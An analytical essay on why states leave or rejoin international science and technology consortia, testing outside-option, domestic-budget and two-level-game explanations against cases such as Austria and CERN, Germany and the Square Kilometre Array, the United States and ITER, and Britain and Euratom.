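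Albrecht Wagner, who directed the German accelerator laboratory DESY, didn't accept annual budgeting as an excuse. He told Physics Today that Germany also sets its budget every year or two, but its parliamentary committees consult the affected agencies before they cut anything. If he was right, the danger comes more from a few leaders being able to rewrite the budget at the last minute, without consulting anyone who knows what each line pays for, than from how often a legislature votes.

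### A new government with a long list

In February 2025, two weeks after returning to office, President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged. The review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directing agencies to withdraw the country from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The reason given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) is that these bodies "no longer serve American interests".

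The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Cotton Advisory Committee, a centre for restoring cultural property and a forum of European highway laboratories. Different people were now judging the organisations and, as with Canada's three departures, better alternatives are unlikely to explain so many exits at once.

The US withdrawal from 66 international organisations is less drastic than it sounds. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, only a handful of which are on the withdrawal list. A few of the UN bodies on the list, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the US has no membership to end. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, in Fox News' *Marco Rubio*, called the departures from bodies outside the UN "pruning around the margins". Devex's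 *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* suggested the list was perhaps as much a signal to the president's supporters as a break with the international system.

The memberships the administration kept are harder to explain by domestic politics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that the United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. The listed bodies are mostly ones in which it has less influence and whose work on development, the environment or gender the administration dislikes. The outside-option view predicts roughly this pattern, in which a government stays where membership gives it the most. The election explains why the review took place in 2025, but how much this government valued each membership probably had a large influence on the results.

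The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), updated in late October, describes the US administration as still leaving more than 30 UN bodies. According to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026), the United States gave notice in September that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that only Russia and Belarus had left before. Some of the announced exits may never take effect.

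Few of the 66 bodies resemble a technology consortium. Neither ITER nor the International Space Station is on the list, and the United States is only an observer at CERN. The space station shows how a change of priorities can affect a large joint project, even without an election. In 2004, three years into his presidency, Bush announced a return to the Moon and downgraded the station. Neal Lane, President Clinton's former science adviser, told Physics Today that the administration did not consult the other partners first. A former head of the Italian space agency expected the Americans to abandon the station after 2015, but in January 2026 Congress was still instructing NASA to use it as fully as possible.

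### The science cuts and Congress

In its budget request at the end of May 2025, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's support for the Large Hadron Collider from $20.5 million to $12 million. It also proposed cutting funding for LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves with partners in Europe, from $48 million to $29 million, and running only one of the two sites. Science|Business found no explanation for the cuts in the budget documents. The foundation said only that it was setting priorities in a "constrained fiscal environment".

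These reductions are about 40 per cent each. *The Week of June 2, 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports a proposed cut of 57 per cent for the foundation as a whole, so the two partnerships would have lost a smaller share than the average programme. If the administration had decided that they were a bad deal for the United States, it would probably have cut them by more than the rest. They seem to have been included in a general reduction, which fits the domestic view.

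Congress refused most of the deep cuts proposed for science agencies. The House passed spending bills without them on 8 January 2026, the day after Trump signed the memorandum on the 66 bodies, and Trump signed the bills into law on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law kept the foundation's research account level and barred it from cutting any directorate more than 5 per cent below its 2024 budget. The foundation therefore had little reason to cut one facility's funding by 40 per cent, though the law did not rule this out. Congress did withdraw support from Mars Sample Return, a joint plan with the European Space Agency to bring Martian rock to Earth.

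In April 2026 the administration made much the same request again. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the request included a 94 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation's office for international science. The figures for ITER come from the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and from Zhang's report on the 2026 law.

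| | Fiscal 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 law | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | about $9.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $4.0 billion |
| US contribution to ITER | $200 million | about $75 million | $171 million | $77.5 million |

Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for the foundation and for NASA's science programmes, while House appropriators backed cuts of 20 and 17 per cent. Last year's final figures were closer to the Senate's than to the House's, as Scientific American noted, so a cut as large as the president wants seems unlikely.

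International organisations have done worse than the laboratories, partly because money Congress provides does not always reach them. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* reported in January that Congress was set to provide $1.7 billion in the State Department's main accounts for these bodies, although the administration had asked for $0.3 billion. The administration has still delayed or stopped some payments. At the end of September 2026 the United States owed $1.31 billion to the UN's regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from a limit Congress set in 1994.

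### Why one project and not another

States rarely leave international organisations because of tighter budgets or changes of government, though both are common. Most of CERN's 20 members were in recession in 2009, but only Austria announced that it would leave, and only two countries, Yugoslavia and Spain, had ever left before. Many nationalist governments also stay in the organisations they complain about. A domestic shock can explain why a government starts looking for something to cut, but a full explanation also has to cover why it picks a particular project.

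The usual reply is that shocks hit projects that are large, visible and short of supporters at home, but the evidence on size is mixed. Size clearly mattered in Austria, where CERN took up most of the budget line and no other saving on it could have freed as much money. The American withdrawals, however, were mostly from organisations that received little US money. By the Center for Global Development's count, the United States has left or is leaving 22 of the 160 international organisations it funded in 2023. Those 22 received 4 per cent of the funding, or less than 1 per cent without the World Health Organization and UNESCO. The large organisations kept their American membership but lost much of their American funding. US commitments to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

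Whether a government targets large or small bodies may depend on why it is cutting. A government that needs money has to take it from something large, and it can often do so without leaving. If it mainly wants to be seen leaving, small bodies are convenient because it gives up little influence and the number of departures still makes the news. The reply about size would then work only if we already knew what the government wanted, which limits its use for prediction.

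Visibility is an even less reliable predictor. ITER suffered in 2007 partly because it belonged to a programme that Bush's opponents associated with him, but CERN's fame helped to keep Austria in. The newspaper *Oesterreich* ran a headline about a "government in a black hole", and the petition attracted nearly 190 signatures for every particle physicist in the country. If visibility can either endanger or protect a project, it can explain any outcome after the event. The time opponents had to respond may have mattered more. Hahn announced his decision before the cabinet, parliament and president had approved it, so opponents had a chance to organise. Congressional leaders made their cut in the last days of a budget negotiation, and ITER's supporters learned of it too late.

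There is better evidence that supporters at home matter. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes*, found that the Great Lakes Fisheries Commission, which controls a parasitic fish that threatens American and Canadian fisheries, kept about the same US funding in fiscal 2025 as before, while many equally obscure organisations lost theirs. Members of Congress also protect institutions in their states. In December 2025, Colorado's two senators blocked a deal on five spending bills to defend an atmospheric research centre there. Although ITER is in France, Congress gave it more than twice what the administration requested for 2026, possibly because American companies make much of the hardware that the United States contributes.

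LIGO's location in the United States offered less protection from the White House. Both of its sites are there, and the administration proposed to run only one of them. So the reply may hold for legislators, who answer to particular places, but may not hold for a president or minister who does not.

The argument about supporters also makes the domestic view harder to separate from the view that members leave for better outside options. A project often has few supporters in a country because little of the benefit goes there, and then the country's net benefit from membership really is low. In its 2027 request for fusion, the administration wants to spend $93 million less on ITER, which is running years late, but $43 million more on fusion research outside it. That could be a budget cut to a project with weak support, or a government deciding that it can do better on its own. The Austrian case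 is easier to classify, because CERN had many supporters in the country and the science ministry had not consulted them.

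## The view that domestic approval decides which payoffs count

Austria stayed in CERN because its science minister needed unanimous cabinet approval to withdraw, and the chancellor's party refused. A third view of withdrawal accepts that governments compare membership with the alternatives, as core analysis assumes, but holds that the result depends on who has to approve the decision at home, as it did in Austria. A benefit to people without a say may have no effect on the decision, and a small loss to a party with a veto may outweigh a larger benefit to the country.

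The model behind this view comes from *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), which describes negotiation between states as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from each state seek a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification can be a parliamentary vote, but Putnam also used the word for informal approval by ministries, interest groups or an army, so the model isn't limited to democracies.

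### The agreements a government can get approved

A state's win-set is the set of international (Level I) agreements that would gain the necessary majority among its domestic constituents (Level II) in a yes-or-no vote. Constituents can't amend the text without reopening the talks, so they compare it only with having no agreement. Two states can agree only on terms that lie in both win-sets.

Suppose two states are dividing a joint benefit of 10. A's constituents will approve any share of 3 or more, and B's any share of 4 or more, so A can receive anything from 3 to 6. If B's parliament insists on at least 6, A can receive only 3 to 4, and B's negotiator gains from having less freedom. If the parliament insists on at least 8, no split is acceptable to both sides and there is no deal.

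In this model, better outside options mean that constituents would lose less without an agreement, so they will approve fewer agreements. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. But some people within a country would lose more than others. A ministry that could spend the subscription on its own programmes may lose nothing, while the physicists who use the laboratory would lose a great deal.

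Such divisions can also help cooperation. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a minority within each government already wanted the policy it promised, but prevailed only because other countries were demanding it. When a state is thinking of leaving a consortium, its partners may have similar allies inside its government.

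Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government decides not to comply, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to comply but can't get approval. The missing American payment to ITER for fiscal 2008 looks involuntary, since the Department of Energy stood by its commitment and Congress removed the money. Outsiders can't always tell which kind they are seeing, because a negotiator who has changed his mind has a reason to blame his legislature. Better terms may bring back a government that defected voluntarily, but they will do little for one that lost a budget vote over an unrelated issue.

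Putnam reasoned that even the possibility of involuntary defection affects bargaining, because a partner who doubts that the other side can ratify a deal will ask for a larger side payment before accepting it. A state with an unpredictable legislature may therefore get worse terms in a consortium even if it always pays in the end.

### When leaving needs approval too

Putnam wrote about making agreements. When his model is applied to leaving them, much depends on what happens by default if people at home can't agree. Austria's membership of CERN would continue unless the cabinet voted unanimously to end it, so disagreement kept the country in. Congress must vote every year to fund the American contribution to ITER, which means disagreement can stop the money. The same domestic opinions could therefore keep a country in good standing under Austria's rule but put it in arrears under the American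 one.

A state may also need less domestic approval to drop an international commitment than to make one. In the US, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, but in January 2026 the president needed only a memorandum to direct agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies.

The three-member example shows how a domestic veto can keep a state in a consortium. A, B and C divide 12 as (5, 4, 3), and v(AB) has risen to 10. Core analysis predicts that A and B will leave or win better terms, since together they receive only 9. They plan a separate project that would give A 5.5 and B 4.5. But B is governed by a coalition of two parties, and either can veto withdrawal. One party represents industry, which gets 1 of B's 4, and the other represents the universities, which get 3. In the new project, industry would get 3 and the universities 1.5. B as a whole would gain 0.5, but the universities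 would lose half their payoff, so their party vetoes withdrawal.

Industry could in principle compensate the universities for agreeing to leave, because it gains 2 and they lose 1.5. But if its gain consists of contracts and skilled jobs, it may have no practical way to pay them. B then stays in a consortium that it could profitably leave. If C understands B's politics, it has no need to give up any of its 3.

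A domestic veto also changes which side payments work. Putnam argued that the value of a side payment depends on how much it improves the chance of ratification, whatever it is worth to the country as a whole. In the earlier version of the example, C's science ministry wanted to leave because it paid a subscription of 5 and cared about only 4 of the 8 in benefits. If C's firms received an extra contract worth 2, the ministry would still want to leave. Cutting the subscription by 1 would cost the partners half as much and would remove the ministry's reason to go.

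A and B have no room for a much larger cut. With the subscription at 4, C receives 4 and A and B share 8, which is exactly what they could originally produce without C. If the ministry cared about only 3.5 of the benefits, the cut would have to be 1.5, and A and B would do better to let C leave.

Putnam suggested a test based on this reasoning. If states often aim their concessions at undecided groups in the other country, his model describes them better than one that treats each state as a single actor.

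### National arms firms

A company can have a veto in practice without any formal role. Heads of government sometimes want a joint weapon for diplomatic reasons, while a firm that could build a national one may have the most to lose from collaboration. Andrew Moravcsik studied European weapons collaboration from 1975 to 1985 in *Armaments Among Allies* (1993), a chapter in a book that applied the two-level approach to a range of negotiations. Thiem (2011), in *Conditions of intergovernmental armaments cooperation in Western Europe, 1996–2006*, places the chapter among studies that trace the fate of joint projects to conflicts of interest between governments and firms.

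Moravcsik's 1990 article, *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, explains why governments give way to their national arms makers. Weapons stay in service for two decades or more, so a maker that loses one large contract may not survive to compete for the next. Politicians are unwilling to let a national champion close, so they try to keep it supplied with orders. An efficient European industry would need fewer firms, and the French industry alone had an estimated 60,000 surplus jobs. Moravcsik thought disputes over which firms should keep designing weapons had blocked more of the recent proposals for large joint projects than any other cause.

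Thiem cites a rule that a joint weapon programme with p partners costs √p times as much to develop as a national one. If the partners share that cost equally, each pays about 71 per cent of the national cost in a group of two, 58 per cent in a group of three and 50 per cent in a group of four. Because each partner pays less in a bigger group, no smaller group can save money by leaving, so equal sharing is always in the core. On development costs alone, no joint weapon programme should ever break up, yet several have. Either the partners wanted different weapons, which the rule does not account for, or national savings did not decide the matter.

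Both explanations have some support in the European fighter talks, which France left in 1985. France wanted an aircraft of 8,500 kilograms and Britain one of 11,000, and West Germany proposed 9,500 as a compromise. France's would-be partners also agreed, West Germany reluctantly, to make Dassault the prime contractor. In August Émile Blanc, who ran the French arms procurement agency, asked the defence minister, Charles Hernu, for permission to withdraw. Hernu's approval was enough, whereas Austria's minister had needed the agreement of the whole cabinet. Hernu relied on the judgement of Blanc, whose agency worked closely with Dassault.

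France also had less to lose from a failed agreement than West Germany did. According to Moravcsik, France bought about 80 per cent of its major weapons at home in the late 1980s, while West Germany bought only 45 per cent. But leaving was expensive. Dassault needed to build around 40 aircraft a year for export to avoid drastic restructuring, and in 1986 and 1987 it won only one new foreign order. France paid for the Rafale by itself, while four governments shared the cost of the Eurofighter. This would fit the view that the firm's interests counted for more than the taxpayer's. But France also had a military reason to leave, because its navy needed a fighter light enough for aircraft carriers.

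Firms don't have this power everywhere. British governments pushed aircraft makers into joint projects even when the makers were lobbying for promising national designs. Sometimes the decision also passes to people industry can't easily persuade. In the 2016 referendum, British voters chose to leave the European Union. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021) reports that 80 per cent of 773 businesses polled beforehand by the Confederation of British Industry thought it best to remain and 5 per cent thought it best to leave.

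### Whether shared threats overcome domestic resistance

DeVore and Stai (2019), in *When Collaboration Works*, argue that researchers have underrated security. They agree that military headquarters or company managers may turn against a joint weapon during the decades it takes to complete, but they say a threat shared by the partners gives governments a strong motive to overcome opposition at home. Allies also gain more from joint weapons, because their forces can operate together more easily and they have less reason to fear that a partner will cut off supplies.

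Moravcsik judged in 1990 that security concerns were "rarely of decisive importance". The two positions give security very different weight, though they don't flatly contradict each other, because Moravcsik was explaining why governments buy weapons at home. The 1985 talks support Moravcsik's view. All five governments belonged to NATO and faced the same Soviet threat, so that threat can't explain why only France left. France had withdrawn from NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and may have felt less bound to its allies, but Spain was also outside the command and stayed with the Eurofighter.

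More recent evidence is mixed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, attributes a wave of new joint arms ventures since 2022 to a shared urgency to deter Russia, and possibly China. But the Franco-German fighter programme failed in the same period. A threat may even hurt a slow joint programme by making weapons that are available sooner more attractive.

*Why States Arm and Why, Sometimes, They Do So Together* proposes using different theories for different domains, such as high-end and low-end weapons. Perhaps a shared threat is enough to save an ammunition programme, where no national champion's future is at stake, but not enough to save a fighter programme. That would fit the cases, but there are so few that one could easily draw the line between domains to suit the results.

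### Why most states with a reason to leave stay

Earlier statistical work linked withdrawal to preference divergence, the distance between a state's policy positions and those of the other members. But most states with divergent preferences stay, and some states leave even though their preferences are close to the other members'. In a conference draft, Weyrauch looked for an explanation in domestic politics.

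Research on coalition governments offers two opposite predictions. If every party can veto withdrawal, coalitions should leave less often than single-party governments. But they might leave more often, because a small party could force an exit by threatening to bring the government down, and the parties can share the blame for leaving. Weyrauch expected vetoes to prevail when a conflict with other members had drawn public attention to the issue. Without such a conflict, he thought one determined party could more easily get its way.

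His data cover democracies' memberships of international organisations from 1965 to 2014, with one observation for each country, organisation and year. He counts a membership as ending in exit if it ends for any reason except the organisation's dissolution. He counts a state as having an "incentive" to leave if its position, estimated from votes in the United Nations General Assembly, is more than one standard deviation from the other members' average.

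Coalition governments were not clearly more or less likely to leave than other governments (the estimated effect on the log-odds of exit was −0.32, with a standard error of 0.37), and the number of parties in government made no clear difference either. Weyrauch then looked only at the ministers responsible for foreign affairs, foreign economic relations and the economy. He reports no effect from their belonging to different parties, but his appendix gives an estimate of −0.64, which would cut the odds of exit by almost half. That estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it offers some support for the veto argument.

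His main finding concerns how far these ministers' parties disagree about international cooperation. Let d be the amount of disagreement on Weyrauch's scale, and let I be 1 if the state has an incentive to leave and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from the control variables, the estimated log-odds of exit change by

1.69 I + 0.57 d − 0.68 I d

The table converts this into odds of exit, relative to a government whose relevant ministers agree and which has no incentive to leave.

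| Disagreement among ministers (d) | No incentive | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Without an incentive to leave, exit becomes more likely as the ministers' parties move apart. With one, disagreement hardly matters, since its estimated effect falls from 0.57 to −0.11. Weyrauch's explanation is that vetoes matter where there is an incentive and determined minorities matter where there isn't. His estimates support the explanation based on minorities much better than the one based on vetoes, so he explains why some states leave without an incentive better than why most states with one stay. The estimates also suggest that an incentive matters most when ministers agree, as a two-level model would predict, but the estimated effect in that case is imprecise (1.69, with a standard error of 0.99).

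The way Weyrauch measured incentives may explain part of the puzzle. In his codebook, 63 per cent of observations count as having an incentive, while exits occur in only one or two of every thousand. A condition this common can't do much to identify such rare events. In the model comparing coalition and single-party governments, the incentive had no clear effect of its own.

UN votes are also a doubtful measure of governments' interests in technology consortia, since two governments can vote differently on disarmament or the Middle East and still want the same telescope. Weyrauch himself calls for a better measure of incentives, a more precise account of domestic conflict, and research on disputes within single parties. His list of relevant ministers leaves out science and defence, so it would have missed Hahn, who tried to take Austria out of CERN, and Hernu, who took France out of the fighter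 talks.

All these estimates are fragile because exits are rare. The sample behind the table contained only about 40 to 60 exits, if they were as common there as in the full dataset. The strongest predictor throughout was the number of exits from the same organisation in the same year, which Weyrauch takes as a sign that withdrawal is contagious. He doesn't say whether that number excludes the exit being predicted. If it doesn't, some of the effect is automatic, because each exit adds to the count used to predict it.

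### Whether any exit could contradict the combined view

The domestic approval view explains events that neither of the other views explains well, such as Austria's reversal over CERN, but it requires much more information. Core analysis of three states needs seven coalition values. If each state has three domestic actors whose approval matters, an analyst must know what each actor would get in each of the four coalitions its state could belong to, including the state alone and the full consortium. That makes 36 payoffs, as well as an approval rule for each state. Most of the payoffs would be guesses, so an analyst could choose them to fit almost any outcome.

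Without further restrictions, no exit could contradict the combined view. An analyst can always say that a state left because the people who mattered wanted to go, or that it stayed because someone stopped it. Putnam wrote that a testable two-level theory needs a theory of domestic politics that identifies the main actors, their power and their preferences. If an analyst specifies these in advance, an exit that goes ahead even though an actor with a veto stands to lose from it would count against the view. So would a failed exit that every actor with a veto had wanted.

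This kind of test is easier with formal vetoes than with informal ones, because anyone can look up whether a cabinet has to be unanimous. Dassault, for example, had no legal power to keep France in or take it out. Inferring the company's influence from whether France stayed or left would be circular, because that influence is supposed to explain the outcome.

Even insiders find domestic preferences difficult to establish. Hahn sat in the same cabinet as the Social Democrats and still announced a withdrawal that they would not support. Foreign partners are likely to do worse. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn in 1978 were usually wrong about domestic politics in the other countries.

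## How to tell the explanations apart in disputed cases

A budget crisis changes what membership is worth, so the same exit can support both the outside-option view and the domestic view. In the three-member example, C pays a subscription of 5 for a benefit of 8. Suppose that a crisis forces C's government to cut hospitals and schools, and let λ be the value at home of one unit of public money. C's net benefit from membership is then

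8 − 5λ

In normal times λ is 1. If a crisis raises λ above 1.6, membership is worth less to C than the 0 it would get alone, so C leaves. We can then accurately say both that C does better outside and that the crisis drove it out.

An analyst who infers the payoffs from the exit itself can make the outside-option view fit any exit in this way. The analyst would conclude that λ was above 1.6 if C left and below 1.6 if C stayed, so neither outcome could count against the view.

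The view can be tested only if someone measures the payoffs beforehand. To estimate λ, an analyst could look at the projects C's ministry has recently rejected. If the best of them would have returned 1.3 for each unit spent, λ is about 1.3 and membership is worth 1.5. The view then predicts that C will stay, and the prediction fails if C leaves.

Similarly, an exit soon after a budget or an election is by itself weak evidence for the domestic view. Governments pass a budget every year, so every exit comes less than a year after one. If elections are held every four years, about half of all exits would come within two years after an election even if elections had no influence.

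Even when payoffs are measured beforehand, the two views differ on what changed. On the outside-option view, the change is in what the consortium produces or what a member could get elsewhere. On the domestic view, the change is in λ or in who decides and what they want.

### Five tests

| Test | Outside-option view | Domestic view |
|---|---|---|
| Did an outside option improve before the exit? | Yes | Not necessarily |
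| Would better terms have kept the member? | Yes, if the others could afford them | Only if they eased the problem at home |
| Did the government cut unrelated commitments at the same time? | No | Often |
| Where did the freed money go? | To a substitute for the project | To savings or unrelated needs |
| What changed before the member returned? | The terms or the alternatives | The government or its finances |

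Better terms can sometimes keep a member that is short of money. If λ is 1.8, membership is worth −1 to C, but cutting its subscription from 5 to 4.4 would raise that to slightly more than 0. A and B would lose 1 between them if C left, so they could afford the discount of 0.6. A government whose only problem is money should therefore ask for a discount or a delay before leaving. If it leaves without asking, its priorities have probably changed as well.

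The result of tracing where the money went depends on what counts as a substitute. A finance ministry sees almost any other project as an alternative use of the money, so the test is more informative if a substitute has to serve the purpose for which the country joined. If a country leaves a telescope project, for example, another telescope would count as a substitute but a particle accelerator would not.

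An analyst must identify the people who had to approve the exit before using these tests on the view that domestic approval decides which payoffs count. If that view is right, the member will return when those people are replaced or get something they want.

### Germany and the Square Kilometre Array

The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) is a radio telescope with sites in South Africa and Australia. In May 2014 Georg Schütte, a state secretary at Germany's research ministry, wrote to the project's director general, Philip Diamond, that German membership would end on 30 June 2015, two years after it began. *Germany set to pull out of €2bn radio telescope* (Dacey, 2014) reports that the ministry had to find money for two large facilities in Germany, an X-ray laser in Hamburg and an accelerator centre in Darmstadt.

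Either explanation fits this decision. Germany hosted both facilities, so it could expect more jobs and contracts for its money from them than from a telescope in the southern hemisphere. But the ministry also seems to have promised more than it could easily pay for.

The two German facilities were not new alternatives, since Austria had wanted to join both in 2009 with the money it would save by leaving CERN. By 2014 they were due to open in 2017 and 2018, and their costs were pressing. Neither could do radio astronomy. Being outside the SKA had also recently become less attractive for German astronomers, because the project had adopted new data rules in the spring of 2014. Physics Today's *Germany to exit the SKA* (2014) reports Diamond as saying that these rules would severely limit what non-members could do with the telescope.

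Germany also left before the members had divided the construction costs, so it had no set price to object to. Early estimates put its share at 10 to 12 per cent, or €65 million to €78 million if that applied to the €650 million first phase. Germany had spent only about €3.8 million by then, and could have stayed to negotiate a smaller share. Michael Kramer, who directed the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy in Bonn, called the decision "even more baffling" for this reason.

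A recent change in the research ministry's policy may explain why Germany left the SKA telescope. Physics Today reported that the ministry had begun to favour projects run under a laboratory that it funded. The facilities in Hamburg and Darmstadt had the backing of the Helmholtz Association, a group of German research centres, but the SKA had no such sponsor. The other members could have lowered Germany's share of the cost, but that would not have given the telescope a sponsor within the ministry's system. This suggests that better terms would not have kept Germany in, which favours the domestic explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody is known to have offered Germany a discount.

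The money was meant for different sciences, which supports the same explanation. The SKA would not have needed construction money until about 2017, so leaving did little for the 2014 budget. A ministry spokesperson referred to the costs an international facility would impose "in the future".

It is unclear whether the ministry cut unrelated commitments. Scientific American's *World's Largest Radio Telescope Abandoned by Germany* quoted John Womersley, a former chair of the SKA's founding board, as saying that tight budgets were also affecting other European projects, including a neutron source in Sweden. This is weaker evidence of wider cuts than a series of withdrawals would be.

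As in Austria, the ministry had not consulted the scientists most affected. Germany had about 400 researchers interested in the SKA, more than twice as many as Austria had particle physicists, and Kramer had heard that other ministries were shocked too, but the decision stood. Austria's minister needed a unanimous cabinet, whereas in Germany a letter from a state secretary was apparently enough. Returning was harder, because both chambers of parliament had to approve after the cabinet decided on 20 December 2023 to join the SKA Observatory, the intergovernmental body that now runs the project, according to the Astronomische Gesellschaft's *Decision on Germany's accession to the Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO)*.

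Germany has been a member since 1 November 2024. Between its exit and its return, both the project and the German government changed. The SKA had settled on a design, to which German engineers had contributed, and Olaf Scholz had replaced Angela Merkel as chancellor. His research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, announced in March 2023 that Germany intended to join.

Part of the return came earlier, however, when the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, joined the project's previous governing body in 2019, while Merkel was still in office (Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy, *Joining the Square Kilometre Array*). German scientists therefore still wanted to take part after the exit, but the society's decision doesn't show what the ministry would have done under Merkel. The SKA has also gained the kind of German base it lacked in 2014. According to SKAO (2024), a new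 astrophysics centre in Görlitz will give German astronomers access to the telescope's data. The terms, the ministry's priorities or the new minister could each explain the return.

### The United States and ITER

In 1998 ITER was still a design project, on which the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States had spent 13 years and more than $1 billion. The United States agreed to continue for one more year. Ron Parker, a senior physicist on the project, told Times Higher Education that this was "in effect" notice of withdrawal. American scientists in Germany and Japan prepared to go home, and the ITER site in San Diego was to close.

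The reactor would have cost about $10 billion, more than the partners were willing to pay, and they had already put off construction for three years to look for a cheaper design, with options at about $3 billion. If the four partners had split the cost equally, the American share would have fallen from $2.5 billion to $750 million. A government that objected only to the price had a good reason to wait for the new design. But the cheaper machine would only demonstrate fusion again instead of working as a power station.

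A senior European official said that the United States had shown no interest in construction, and that the other members could continue without it fairly easily. If he was right, they had little reason to make concessions, so their failure to keep the United States doesn't show that no terms would have worked.

There is no sign that the United States had found a better way to pursue fusion. Congress had cut the American fusion budget by about a third for fiscal 1996, and the country's largest fusion reactor, at Princeton, closed in 1997. A government that expected to do better alone would probably have protected its own programme. But the outside-option explanation could still be right even without a better alternative, because ITER itself had become less attractive. It is unclear whether the money saved went to other fusion research or whether the decision to leave was part of a wider round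 of cuts.

President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin the ITER negotiations. By then the other partners had agreed on a smaller reactor at about half the original cost, and Bush had succeeded President Clinton, so both the terms and the government had changed. The evidence slightly favours the terms, because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 1998, when it refused to keep paying for ITER, and again when Bush made his announcement. If Congress was the main obstacle, the cheaper design may have mattered more than the election. But a Republican Congress may have been more willing to follow a Republican president.

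The United States is still a member, but its commitment is again in doubt. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* refers to a "reassessment of how ITER fits in the overall U.S. fusion strategy". ITER accounted for about 30 per cent of the department's fusion science budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. The request for fiscal 2027 would allocate about 10 per cent to ITER.

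This time the United States has alternatives. Heatmap's *House Science Leaders Introduce a $10 Billion Fusion Bill* (2026) reports that 56 fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in a year, and that a Democrat and a Republican in the House want to give the industry about $10 billion of public money. An American exit in the next few years would fit the outside-option view better than the 1998 exit did, because these alternatives were on record before any decision to leave. The domestic view would still be plausible if the exit came as part of general cuts to science funding.

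### Britain, Euratom and ITER

Britain took part in ITER only through the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which it left along with the European Union on 31 January 2020. Its decision in September 2023 not to rejoin Euratom's research programme had different causes from its decision to leave.

The first clearly resulted from domestic politics. Euratom is legally separate from the EU, but the European Court of Justice has jurisdiction over it, and its treaty requires members to let nuclear specialists from other member states work freely. World Nuclear News' *UK and EU continue talks over Euratom* cites the Institute for Government, a British think tank, as saying that both conditions conflicted with the limits that prime ministers Theresa May and Boris Johnson had set for the Brexit negotiations. Neither condition concerned the merits of ITER, and a cheaper subscription would not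 have removed them. Britain was also leaving the EU's other institutions.

Johnson's government tried to keep Britain in ITER. Coblentz (2021) reported in *The UK will remain part of ITER* that, under a December 2020 agreement, Britain would take part in Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages the EU's contribution to the reactor. Britain had not left for a better alternative, and the government did not plan to use the exit to save money on fusion.

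The agreement stalled because of a dispute over trade in Northern Ireland, which the two sides resolved only in February 2023. Meanwhile, British companies couldn't bid for new ITER contracts. Britain had been involved in 255 Fusion for Energy contracts between 2009 and 2020, but *Scientists across the country frozen out of Euratom fusion energy collaborations* (Research Professional News, 2023) reported, citing the agency, that only 10 were still active. A returning member can't easily win back construction contracts that have gone to other firms.

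Ministers stated their conditions before deciding. In April 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to two parliamentary committees that she preferred to join the EU's research programmes, but that the terms for Euratom had to reflect the lack of British access since 2021. If the terms weren't good enough, Britain would expand its own fusion programme. The government also said, in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*, that any deal had to reflect two years in which British firms could not compete for ITER contracts.

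Of the evidence in the three cases, these statements come closest to measuring payoffs beforehand. They identify what membership had lost and what Britain would do instead, which the government then did. They aren't neutral, because ministers were still bargaining with the EU and had reasons to sound willing to walk away. The science minister, George Freeman, had also said that failing to join Euratom's programme would damage British fusion work, according to Research Professional News' *Science minister anticipates damage to national fusion work*.

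The EU did not ask Britain to pay for 2021 and 2022, but this could not restore the lost contracts. Science|Business's *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) quotes Nick Walkden, British director of the Fusion Industry Association, as saying that the decision "might have been very different" if firms had still been able to bid. He represented companies that stood to gain from the domestic programme, but his explanation fits what ministers had written in April.

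Budget pressure is a poor explanation for Britain's 2023 decision to stay out of Fusion for Energy and Euratom's research programme. Britain's share of Fusion for Energy's €1.4 billion budget for 2021 to 2025 would have been more than €150 million, according to the Financial Times' *EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment*. Euratom's research programme had a similar budget, so a similar share would have brought the total to about €300 million. The government instead promised up to £650 million, or about €760 million, by 2027 for a domestic fusion programme that was a direct substitute. The periods differ, but staying out clearly wasn't a way to spend less. Britain also joined the EU's main research programme and its Earth observation programme at the same time, so it was not cutting its European commitments generally.

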